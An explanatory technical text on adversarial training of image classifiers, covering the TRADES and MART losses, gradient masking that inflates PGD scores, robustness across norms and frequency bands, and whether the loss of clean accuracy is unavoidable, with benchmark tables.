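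Lowering either natural error or robust error can raise the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the "images" are points on a line, divided into segments of length ε whose true classes alternate. A classifier that labels every point correctly has no natural error, but every point lies within ε of the other class, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every point the same label has a robust error of 50%. Here the attacker can move a point into a segment where the true class is different. The standard budgets for photographs are meant to rule this out, so the example proves that a trade-off can exist, but not that one must exist for photographs.

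### The upper bound

Both errors are counts, which change in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise them directly. Zhang and colleagues bounded them with a surrogate loss φ, a smoother function that is large when a prediction is wrong. They worked with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a score f(x) whose sign is the prediction. The product f(x)y is positive when the prediction is correct. One suitable φ is the hinge loss, φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0). Their bound is

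R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R*_φ ) + E[ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of φ( f(x)f(x′)/λ ) ]

The left side is the robust error minus the lowest natural error any classifier could achieve. On the right, R_φ(f) is the average surrogate loss on unmodified images, and R*_φ is its lowest possible value. The function ψ depends on φ and converts excess error into excess loss; for the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ. The constant λ can be any positive number.

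The first term on the right covers the natural error, and the second covers the boundary error. If the attacker can flip the prediction for an image x, some permitted x′ has a score of zero or of the opposite sign, so f(x)f(x′) ≤ 0. Since φ is decreasing and φ(0) ≥ 1, φ is at least 1 at that value. Each vulnerable image therefore adds at least as much to the second term as to the boundary error.

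The theorem requires the loss φ to be non-negative, to satisfy φ(0) ≥ 1, and to be classification-calibrated. Calibration means that whenever one class is more likely than the other, a score with the wrong sign has a strictly higher expected loss than the best score. The hinge and logistic losses both qualify. The theorem makes no assumption about the data and almost none about the classifier.

Zhang and colleagues call the bound the tightest possible, in a worst-case sense. If φ also falls to zero for large arguments, then for any value of the left side between 0 and 1, some combination of data, classifier and λ brings the two sides arbitrarily close together. No smaller bound of this kind could therefore hold for all data and classifiers, but the bound may still be loose for a particular network. They tested it on networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 3s and described the gap between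 the two sides as very small. The gap was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, but the robust error was only about 0.6%, so the bound was roughly twice the error.

### From two classes to many

The theorems cover only two classes. For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues use what they describe as a heuristic: they replace φ with cross-entropy and move 1/λ outside the loss, where it acts as a weight. They also leave ψ⁻¹ out of the training objective and use λ to compensate approximately. Training then searches for the maximum but may not find it. The theory therefore motivates the loss used on CIFAR-10 but provides no guarantees about the resulting network.

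In its usual form, with β = 1/λ, the loss for one image is

L = −ln p_y(x) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

where p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one such list is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over k of p_k ln(p_k / q_k)

It is zero when the two lists are the same. (The 2019 paper's formula has the cross-entropy between the two predictions instead. This is larger by an amount that doesn't depend on x′, so the search for x′ is the same, but the weight updates can differ.)

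For each batch of images, the algorithm does the following:

1. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each image. Without this, the search could not start, because the divergence has its minimum at the image itself and its gradient there is zero.
2. Starting from the noisy image, it takes PGD steps that raise the divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used ten steps of 0.007 and a budget of 0.031.
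3. It computes the cross-entropy on the unmodified images and adds β times the divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions.
4. It updates the network's weights to lower this total.

PGD training, by contrast, uses the true label in its search and updates the weights on the perturbed images alone.

### What β trades

Suppose there are two classes, the first is correct, and β is 6. The network gives probabilities of (0.7, 0.3) for the unmodified image and (0.5, 0.5) for the perturbed one.

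- The cross-entropy on the unmodified image is −ln 0.7 = 0.357.
- The divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.082.
- The TRADES loss is 0.357 + 6 × 0.082 = 0.85.
- The PGD training loss for the same perturbed image is −ln 0.5 = 0.69.

The two totals are on different scales, so the larger one doesn't mean that TRADES is stricter. The useful comparison is how each loss changes when the predictions change. If the network raises the correct class's logit on the unmodified image by a small amount t, the cross-entropy falls by 0.30t. But the clean prediction also moves further from the perturbed one, which raises the divergence by about 0.18t. With β = 1, the total falls, so training makes the network more confident on the unmodified image. With β = 6, the total rises by about 0.77t, so training makes it less confident. The balance tips at a β of about 1.7. (In a real network, both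 predictions depend on the same weights and can't move independently.)

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of β on whole networks, using budgets of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on MNIST:

| β | CIFAR-10, unmodified | CIFAR-10, under PGD | MNIST, unmodified | MNIST, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 99.24% | 95.57% |
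| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, increasing β from 0.1 to 1 lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.3 points and raised accuracy under PGD by 18.2 points. Increasing it from 1 to 5 lowered ordinary accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised accuracy under PGD by only 6.0. On MNIST, an easier task, ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

### Stable but wrong predictions

The divergence compares two predictions without using the true label. This allows unlabelled images to contribute to the penalty, but it also means the penalty discourages changes from a wrong prediction to a right one.

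Suppose the network wrongly predicts (0.3, 0.7) for the unmodified image, and a perturbation changes this to (0.5, 0.5). The prediction has improved, but the divergence is again 0.082. Training reduces the divergence by pulling the two predictions together, which lowers the true class's probability on the perturbed copy, whereas PGD training would raise it. The cross-entropy term still pushes the prediction for the unmodified image towards the true class. If that fails, perhaps because the image is unusual, the network can end up making the same wrong prediction for every perturbation within the budget.

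MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training), which Yisen Wang, Difan Zou and colleagues proposed in 2020, treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes the experiment that motivated it. A network trained with PGD misclassified 13% of its training images. Leaving those images unperturbed during training drastically reduced final robustness, whereas leaving the same number of correctly classified images unperturbed had only a slight effect.

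MART's loss has two parts:

L = BCE( p(x′), y ) + β · ( 1 − p_y(x) ) · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

Boosted cross-entropy (BCE) is −ln p_y(x′) − ln(1 − the highest probability of any wrong class). It compares the prediction for the perturbed image with the true label, which TRADES never does. The factor 1 − p_y(x) makes the penalty larger when the network gives the true class a low probability on the clean image. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) weights this penalty by 6, following the original MART paper. With that weight, the divergence of 0.082 adds 0.15 to the loss when the clean prediction is (0.7, 0.3) and 0.35 when it is (0.3, 0.7).

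So the pull towards stable wrong predictions remains in MART. It strengthens the consistency penalty on misclassified images, but counteracts it by also training on their true labels. *A3T* (2022), which proposes another way to handle misclassified images, argues that MART fills the space around them with samples of both the true class and the wrongly predicted one.

### The 2019 results and a fairer comparison

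With β = 6, Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 84.92% of unmodified images correctly and 56.61% under 20 steps of PGD. With β = 1, the figures were 88.64% and 49.14%. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 47.04% under the same attack. Running PGD for 1,000 steps lowered the β = 6 score only to 56.43%.

AutoAttack lowered TRADES's score further, to 53.08% on the RobustBench leaderboard, but it also lowered the score of Mądry and colleagues' network, to 44.04%, so TRADES kept a lead of nine points. TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. Attackers needed ℓ2 changes 11.41% larger on average to defeat it than to defeat the runner-up. They saw only the predicted labels, so misleading gradients are unlikely to explain the win.

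The nine-point lead does not isolate the effect of the TRADES loss, however, because the two networks came from different research groups with different training recipes. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, trained both methods under one protocol, with the same optimiser, 200 passes through the data, batches of 128 images and three random seeds. They used β = 6 and four kinds of data augmentation. These are the means for the larger of their two architectures, WideResNet-34-10, on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

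| Augmentation | PGD training, unmodified | PGD training, AutoAttack | TRADES, unmodified | TRADES, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 85.11% | 51.63% | 84.53% | 52.92% |
| Cutout | 84.42% | 52.07% | 85.63% | 53.28% |
| AutoAugment | 84.91% | 50.68% | 87.37% | 52.76% |
| AugMix | 83.38% | 52.17% | 84.06% | 47.71% |

With basic augmentation, TRADES scored almost the same as the 2019 network had under AutoAttack, but PGD training scored 7.6 points higher than Mądry and colleagues' network. So most of the original lead probably came from a weak baseline. The remaining lead of one or two points in the first three rows is probably real, because it is larger than the variation between seeds.

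TRADES's advantage doesn't hold in every setting. Sournac and colleagues also tested a smaller network and CIFAR-100, for 16 combinations of data, network and augmentation. TRADES had the higher mean accuracy under AutoAttack in ten of them and the higher ordinary accuracy in twelve. On CIFAR-100, its largest lead under AutoAttack was 0.4 points and its largest deficit was 1.6 points.

Uncertainty scores also separated errors from correct predictions less well after TRADES than after PGD training. With basic augmentation on the larger CIFAR-10 network, a randomly chosen error on unmodified images had a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction 87% of the time after PGD training and 80% of the time after TRADES. One possible reason is that a large β also lowers confidence on correct predictions. The difference matters for systems that use uncertainty scores to decide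 which images to pass to a person.

### Runs that only look robust

Most TRADES networks score a few points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, a TRADES network scored 51.59% under 20 steps of PGD and 46.98% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. But *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) found runs with a much larger gap.

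TRADES drew suspicion because it resembles logit pairing, an earlier family of methods that penalised differences between clean and perturbed logits. Researchers abandoned logit pairing after finding that it could cause gradient masking.

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks, mostly on CIFAR-100, with a budget of 8/255. For each run, they kept the version of the network that scored best under ten steps of PGD on validation images. They then tested it with AutoAttack. These two runs had identical settings (β = 3, batches of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1) and differed only in the random seed:

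| Run | Unmodified | PGD, 10 steps | APGD, cross-entropy | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 23.93% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 19.24% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable network looks better under PGD but is only about half as robust under AutoAttack. The Square attack fooled it on far more images than PGD did, which suggests gradient masking. Selecting the version with the best PGD score makes the problem worse, because masking raises that score.

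To see which settings cause this, Li and colleagues trained ten networks per setting and counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square. The table shows the number of unstable runs out of ten on CIFAR-100:

| β | Rate 0.1, batch 128 | Rate 0.1, batch 256 | Rate 0.1, batch 512 | Rate 0.05, batch 128 | Rate 0.01, batch 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
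| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Masking was more common with a small β, small batches, a high learning rate and data sets with more classes. With β = 1 and batches of 256, one of six runs was unstable on CIFAR-10, compared with all ten on CIFAR-100 and two of three on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. With β = 3, the counts were none of six, seven of ten and three of three. The evidence for the effect of class count is weaker than for the others, because the data sets also differ in other ways and Tiny ImageNet had only three runs per setting.

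These experiments kept the learning rate constant, whereas most researchers lower it during training. Lowering it helped at β = 3, where all three runs were stable, but not at β = 1, where all three were unstable. The β = 1 networks averaged 28.8% accuracy under PGD, and networks with β = 6 averaged 29.4%. Under AutoAttack, the averages were 4.8% and 24.4%. Someone who tuned β using PGD alone would think the two settings about equally robust and might choose β = 1 for its higher ordinary accuracy.

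### Cause and remedy

Li and colleagues tracked how well the attack converged with the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). It estimates, from the gradient at the attack's last point, how much further the loss could rise within the budget, so a value near zero means that the attack has nearly converged. In an unstable run, FOSC rose sharply within one pass through the data while accuracy under PGD barely changed. In some passes, the network even classified the perturbed training images more accurately than the unmodified ones.

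They think the network overfits to the search that TRADES uses in training. The search is meant to raise the divergence, and the weight update is meant to lower it. The update can do this by making the gradient useless to the search, without making the network robust. In the run they examined most closely, the gradient of the divergence term spiked when the trouble began, while that of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady. This fits their explanation, but if the divergence term is to blame, one might expect a larger β to make masking more common, and it makes masking less common.

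Some runs recovered on their own after a large weight update that briefly lowered training accuracy. The proposed remedy is meant to provoke such an update. After each pass through the data, the algorithm checks FOSC on validation images and, if it exceeds a threshold, adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next pass. It also never selects a version of the network whose FOSC is above the threshold.

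With the seeds that had produced unstable runs, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in regular runs. Accuracy fell from 27.6% to 24.5% under PGD and from 54.2% to 52.9% on unmodified images. Part of the improvement may come from the selection rule alone, since it discards the masked versions. A simpler precaution is to use β = 6 and run Square on some validation images before choosing a version.

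Nobody seems to have published a direct replication or rebuttal, but the AugMix row in Sournac and colleagues' comparison seems to show the same problem. The TRADES networks in that row averaged 55.4% under 20 steps of PGD, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points across the three seeds, but 47.7% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. Two ordinary runs at 52% or 53% and one below 40% would produce roughly these numbers. The settings (β = 6, batches of 128 and an initial learning rate of 0.1) nearly match those at which Li and colleagues found one unstable run in ten, although the data set and network were different. Separate results for each seed, including those under Square, would show whether one of the three networks had masked gradients.

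## How does adversarial training change what a classifier is vulnerable to?

Adversarial training lets a classifier withstand larger changes to an image, but usually reduces its accuracy on unmodified images. The gain in robustness is largest for the kind of change used in training, differs between classes, and is much greater for fine patterns than for broad ones.

### One architecture, trained both ways

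MadryLab's *robustness*, a software library from Mądry's research group, includes several ResNet-50s (convolutional networks with 50 layers) that differ mainly in their training. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD, with all budgets in ℓ2:

| Test budget | Standard training | Trained at 0.25 | Trained at 0.5 | Trained at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 92.77% | 90.83% | 81.62% |
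| 0.25 | 7.34% | 81.19% | 82.31% | 75.53% |
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 62.13% | 70.11% | 68.61% |
| 1.0 | 0.00% | 20.66% | 40.22% | 52.61% |
| 2.0 | 0.00% | 0.46% | 4.97% | 18.05% |

The standard network is the most accurate on unmodified images, but its accuracy falls by 88 points at a budget of 0.25. The network trained at a budget of 0.5 is 4.4 points less accurate on unmodified images but loses only 8.5 points at 0.25, so the two accuracy curves cross somewhere below 0.25.

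A larger training budget lowers accuracy on unmodified images but makes accuracy fall more slowly as the test budget grows. Training at 1.0 instead of 0.5 lowers accuracy by 9.2 points on unmodified images and raises it by 12.4 points at a test budget of 1.0. The network trained at 0.5 does slightly better at a test budget of 0.25 than the one trained at 0.25, so matching the training budget to the expected attack isn't always best.

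Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unmodified images more on ImageNet. The standard ResNet-50 falls from 76.13% on unmodified images to 0.03% under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 4/255. Training at 4/255 gives 62.42% on unmodified images and 33.38% under the same attack. Compared with training at 4/255, training at 8/255 lowers accuracy on unmodified images to 47.91% and does not improve accuracy under a 4/255 attack, but it raises accuracy under an 8/255 attack from 12.73% to 19.52%.

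PGD can overestimate robustness, but apparently not by much here. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on two CIFAR-10 networks from the same library, using 1,000 images. The ℓ2-trained network had 70.3% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.5, about the same as under PGD. The ℓ∞-trained network had 51.0% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 53.3% under PGD.

### Why the standard curve starts higher and falls sooner

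*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) explains the shape of the two curves with an invented task. Each input belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals the class 95% of the time. Each weak feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +η for class +1 or −η for class −1.

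Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature predicts the class correctly 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time.

An ℓ∞ attacker can push every weak feature by ε towards the wrong class, which moves the average by ε. The strong feature has a size of 1, so a small ε can't change its sign. The robustness curves of a classifier that uses the average and one that uses only the strong feature can therefore be calculated exactly:

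| ε | Average of the weak features | Strong feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50.0% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.1% | 95% |

Standard training makes a classifier use any feature that improves accuracy on unmodified inputs, even if an attacker can easily change it. Tsipras and colleagues proved this can leave a linear classifier highly vulnerable when the data has one feature that matches the label 95% of the time and many that are each weakly correlated with it. The standard classifier scores above 99% on unmodified inputs but below 1% when an attacker can change each feature by up to ε = 2η, where η is the magnitude of each weak feature's mean. Adversarial training gives a classifier that scores 95% on both.

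The same pattern appeared in linear classifiers on MNIST. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. This supports the explanation that linear classifiers with standard training are vulnerable because they rely on weakly correlated pixels, though deep networks may have other weaknesses too.

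### Robustness in other norms

Making a classifier more robust in one norm can make it less robust in another. Suppose two linear classifiers, with weights (3, 4) and (5, 0), both give an image a score of 1. The image is an ℓ2 distance of 1/5 from both decision boundaries. In ℓ∞, the classifier with weights (5, 0) is more robust, with a distance of 1/5 instead of 1/7. In ℓ1, the one with weights (3, 4) is more robust, with a distance of 1/4 instead of 1/5. Relying on fewer inputs makes a classifier more robust to small changes spread over the whole image but less robust to large changes to a few values.

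Scionis and colleagues measured how adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks do outside their training norm. These are robust accuracies under the largest attack ensemble, on 1,000 images:

| Network | Training norm | ℓ1, 12 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2 | 27.1% | 70.4% | 30.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞ | 4.7% | 58.6% | 51.5% |
| ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
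| Highest-ranked network in ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| Network trained for ℓ1 | ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| Network trained for three norms | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| PGD training for ℓ0 | ℓ0 | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| TRADES for ℓ0 | ℓ0 | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

Much of the robustness carries over between ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 keeps 58.6% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, where the standard ResNet-50 has almost none. Little robustness carries over from ℓ∞ to ℓ1. An ℓ1 budget of 12 lets the attacker change twelve values by their full range, whereas ℓ∞ training at 8/255 includes only small changes to each value. ℓ2 training includes some large changes to individual values, which probably explains why the ℓ2-trained networks do much better against ℓ1 attacks.

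Rankings by the Defense Optimality Index, which compares the area under each network's curve with the best in the pool, show the same pattern. The network that ranks first of 20 in ℓ∞ ranks 13th in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2. The two networks trained for ℓ0 have indices of 56.8% (PGD training) and 72.2% (TRADES) in ℓ0, but only 10.3% and 13.5% in ℓ∞. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, attacks succeed against both networks on every image, so their ℓ∞ robustness is limited to smaller budgets.

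On ImageNet, the rankings are much more similar across the four norms, and three networks from the same paper are near the top in all of them. All ten ImageNet networks were trained for ℓ∞ robustness, so differences in training norm can't affect their order.

Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, report a much larger drop in robust accuracy when the attack uses a different norm from training. They made 45 two-class tasks from CIFAR-10, one for each pair of classes, and trained a ResNet-18 on each with TRADES at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. With the best settings for each task, the networks averaged 73.4% robust accuracy at that budget but 27.9% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.74.

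The ℓ2 budget is the more demanding of the two. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so the ℓ2 budget allows every change that the ℓ∞ budget does, plus many others, such as turning one pixel from black to white. No classifier can therefore score higher at the ℓ2 budget than at the ℓ∞ budget, and part of the 45-point drop comes from the attacker's extra freedom. The ℓ2 budget is also about three and a half times RobustBench's usual 0.5.

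Hagai and Weiss chose an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 to match the length of the largest change the ℓ∞ attacker can make. They also checked by eye that images altered this much looked almost the same as the originals, so it seems fair to want robustness at this budget. But training for it didn't help much, as a version of TRADES that used both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes reached only 28.6% accuracy under ℓ2 attack. A classifier that gives every image the same label would score 50% on these tasks at any budget.

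Some of the accuracy loss seems specific to the norm used in training. Hagai and Weiss found that a ten-class RobustBench model trained for ℓ∞ kept less than 5% accuracy at an ℓ2 perturbation size of 1.74, whereas MadryLab's ResNet-50, trained at an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, keeps 18% at 2.0. The two networks differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The robustness gained from training on visible changes can be just as specific. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ResNet-50s on ImageNet photographs, half of which were overlaid with semi-transparent geometric masks. The networks became more robust to masks with new shapes, but not to masks with new colours.

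### Differences between classes and images

Classes already differ in robustness after standard training. In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues used a verifier on three standard MNIST networks, with 100 test images of each digit, and compared the distributions of distances for every pair of digits. By the p-values they list, the distributions differed significantly for 33, 36 and 38 of the 45 pairs on the three networks, while chance alone would produce about two.

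The weak digits differed between networks, and one network could be more robust than another on one digit but less robust on a different one. The distance to a misclassification also depended on the wrong answer. For example, a 9 could be much closer to being mistaken for one digit than for another. This matters when some mistakes are worse than others, as with traffic signs.

Hagai and Weiss's tasks give some idea of what TRADES does to these differences, because each task has its own pair of classes. The table shows means and standard deviations over the 45 CIFAR-10 pairs:

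| Training | Unmodified images | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.0% ± 9.0 | 32.5% ± 18.4 |
| TRADES, recommended settings | 95.2% ± 5.0 | 58.5% ± 22.1 |
| TRADES, best settings for each pair | 92.7% ± 7.8 | 73.4% ± 17.1 |

After training with TRADES, robust accuracy varied more than twice as much between pairs of classes as ordinary accuracy did. The contrast was greater on Fashion-MNIST, where the standard deviation was 25.6 points for robust accuracy and 5.8 points for ordinary accuracy, so some pairs of clothing types must have stayed very vulnerable to attack.

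With the best settings, average robust accuracy rose by 41 points, but the spread between pairs shrank slightly. The spread would have grown if the pairs that started out weakest had gained least, so they must have tended to gain more than the others. With the recommended settings the spread did grow, so whether the weakest pairs gain least may depend on tuning.

This evidence is weak. The standard networks were less accurate on unmodified images than the TRADES ones, the reverse of the usual result, which suggests that the standard networks were trained badly. Some of their robust accuracy may also come from networks that gave nearly every image the same label. A better test would measure each class's curve for one ten-class architecture under standard training, PGD training and TRADES.

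Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, studied which images a network still misclassifies after PGD training. They measured how far perturbations moved a ResNet-18's logits on CIFAR-10. When they added random noise to the inputs of a standard network, the logits moved further on images that the network then misclassified. When they ran a PGD attack on the PGD-trained network, the logits moved less on the misclassified images.

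Wang and Liu conclude that the network learned the failing images too well during adversarial training, which made its response to them very stable but left the decision boundary too close. Another explanation is that these images had small margins before the attack. An attack that reduces a margin of 5 by 4 leaves the prediction unchanged, but reducing a margin of 1 by only 2 changes it.

The failures also include images that the network misclassified before the attack. In Wang and Liu's main experiments, PGD training gave 82.9% accuracy on unmodified images and 50.6% under PGD, so about a third of the failures were of this kind. Even so, their measurements show that making the logits more stable is not enough to protect an image near the boundary.

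### Distance to the boundary in each frequency band

An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading at low frequencies to fine checkerboards at high ones. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) calculates how much of each pattern the image contains. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) uses the DCT to find which frequencies a network is fragile to. For each image and frequency band, the experiment searches for the smallest change, measured in ℓ2 norm, that uses only patterns from that band and alters the prediction. The median size of this change over many images is the network's margin in the band.

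An input's margin can grow much larger in one direction with little effect on its overall distance to the decision boundary. For a linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and an input with a score of 1, the distance is 0.33 if the attacker can change only the first coordinate, 0.25 if only the second, and 0.20 if both. Reducing the first weight to 0.3 while keeping the score at 1 raises the distance along the first coordinate tenfold, to 3.3, but raises the overall distance only from 0.20 to 0.25.

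On CIFAR-10, networks with standard training had fairly similar margins in every frequency band. Adversarial training greatly increased the margins at high frequencies, in every network and data set in the experiment. This left the networks most fragile to broad, low-frequency changes. The margins were nearly the same on training and test images, so the effect was not limited to images the networks had seen.

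Swapping the low and high frequencies of the images before training also swapped the margins, so the pattern comes from the data and not from a built-in preference of the architecture.

*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) analysed the perturbations produced during adversarial training of a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10. Almost all their energy was at low frequencies throughout training, although the margins grew most at high frequencies. The network therefore did not become robust to high-frequency changes by training on many of them.

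Its explanation is that small changes to the training images can hide useful features from the network. When a high-frequency feature is no longer useful, the network stops responding to it, and the network's margin in that direction grows. This resembles the task invented by Tsipras and colleagues, where adversarial training makes a classifier ignore the weak features. But it is unclear how perturbations with so little high-frequency content can hide high-frequency features. Perhaps those features are so faint in natural photographs that very little energy is enough to hide them.

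Tsipras and colleagues found a related change in the gradient of the loss, which indicates the pixels that affect the prediction most. The gradients of adversarially trained networks match what people notice in the picture much better than those of standard networks.

### Is the loss of ordinary accuracy unavoidable?

In the invented task, it is. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier is correct on a share 1 − δ of unmodified inputs, its robust accuracy at ε = 2η is at most

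p·δ / (1 − p)

where p is the reliability of the strong feature. With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% ordinary accuracy, both can be 95%.

Some attacked inputs are indistinguishable from unmodified inputs of the other class, which limits how accurate a classifier can be on both. If an attacker shifts the weak features of a class +1 input by 2η and its strong feature is right, it looks exactly like a class −1 input whose strong feature is wrong. Any classifier has to give both the same label, and so gets one of them wrong. Strong features are right 19 times as often as they are wrong, so each point of ordinary accuracy above 95% lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points, regardless of how much training data is used.

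Hagai and Weiss reply that real classes don't overlap like this. The standard perturbation budgets are meant to preserve the true label, which amounts to assuming that the classes are separated. Under that assumption, a classifier as simple as one-nearest-neighbour, which gives each image the label of the closest training image in ℓ2, is both accurate and robust. If images of different classes are always at least d₀ apart, its robust accuracy at a budget of d₀/2 approaches 100% as the number of training images grows.

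The training images of CIFAR-10 seem to be well separated. On all 45 two-class tasks, the nearest-neighbour classifier had 100% robust accuracy on the training images at an ℓ2 budget of 1.74, which covers every change allowed by 8/255 in ℓ∞. But on new images, it classified only 75.1% correctly without an attack and 58.8% at 8/255. Separation means that a robust and accurate classifier can exist, but it doesn't show how to learn one from 50,000 training images.

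Gaps between training images also don't prove that every permitted change preserves the true label. Zimmerli and colleagues describe earlier research in which CIFAR-10 robustness rose with model and data size but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fooled people too. A small loss may therefore be unavoidable at 8/255, though much smaller than the current one.

Tsipras and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argue that even if a perfectly robust and accurate classifier exists, current networks may owe some of their accuracy to fragile features, and will lose accuracy when adversarial training stops them from using those features. This seems right as an explanation of why current networks lose accuracy, but it doesn't show that all future networks must.

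Larger models and more data have already reduced the accuracy lost to adversarial training. RobustBench lists a 2019 network, trained with extra unlabelled images, that classifies 89.69% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly and 59.53% under attack. The current leader, which is much larger and used 300 million synthetic images, reaches 93.68% and 73.71%. Both figures rose, so the earlier networks were well short of any point where raising one must lower the other.

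Tsipras and colleagues found that more data had the opposite effect. With few training images, adversarial training improved accuracy on unperturbed images, especially on MNIST, because it acted as a kind of data augmentation. As the training set grew, the standard networks became more accurate than the adversarially trained ones. The two findings are compatible if standard training benefits more from the first tens of thousands of images, while adversarial training keeps improving accuracy long after that.

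Combining two networks can recover much of the ordinary accuracy lost in adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, RobustBench lists a single robust network with 72.58% ordinary accuracy and 38.77% robust accuracy. A system that combines a ResNet-152 and a robust WideResNet, using a third network to mix their outputs, has 12.6 points more ordinary accuracy (85.21%) and almost the same robust accuracy (38.72%). The system is larger, and its unusual design means that its robustness needs to be tested with attacks built specifically against it. If its robust accuracy holds up, most of the single network's loss in ordinary accuracy was avoidable.

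Changes to the training loss have had smaller effects. Wang and Liu added a penalty that encourages the logits to change at a steady rate between the original image and the attacked one, instead of hardly changing at all. These are averages over three runs with a ResNet-18 in ℓ∞:

| Data | PGD training: unmodified | AutoAttack | With the penalty: unmodified | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.92% | 46.74% | 83.20% | 48.00% |
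| CIFAR-100 | 56.56% | 25.02% | 58.22% | 24.88% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 46.32% | 17.07% | 47.68% | 17.77% |

Ordinary accuracy rose in all three cases, while robust accuracy rose in two and barely changed in the third. But adding the penalty to MART on CIFAR-10 lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.5 points.

Scale also seems to help against changes people can easily see. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models on ImageNet with masks, corruptions and style changes. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with an attack success rate about 3 percentage points lower, and a tenfold increase in model size with a rate about 13 points lower. These attacks didn't search for the worst small change, so the results don't show that scale can replace adversarial training.

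### Training for the average change

Some of the cost of adversarial training comes from preparing for the worst change within a budget, however rare it is. If the real danger is random noise and not an attacker, a better measure is probabilistic robustness: the chance that a random change leaves a correct prediction correct. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, propose a training method for this measure, called PAT. These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with two levels of random noise:

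| Training | Unmodified images | Under PGD | Probabilistic robustness, noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.75% | 0.00% | 49.82% | 16.36% |
| PGD training | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| TRADES | 79.62% | 48.78% | 94.33% | 77.33% |
| MART | 78.56% | 51.30% | 94.26% | 78.29% |
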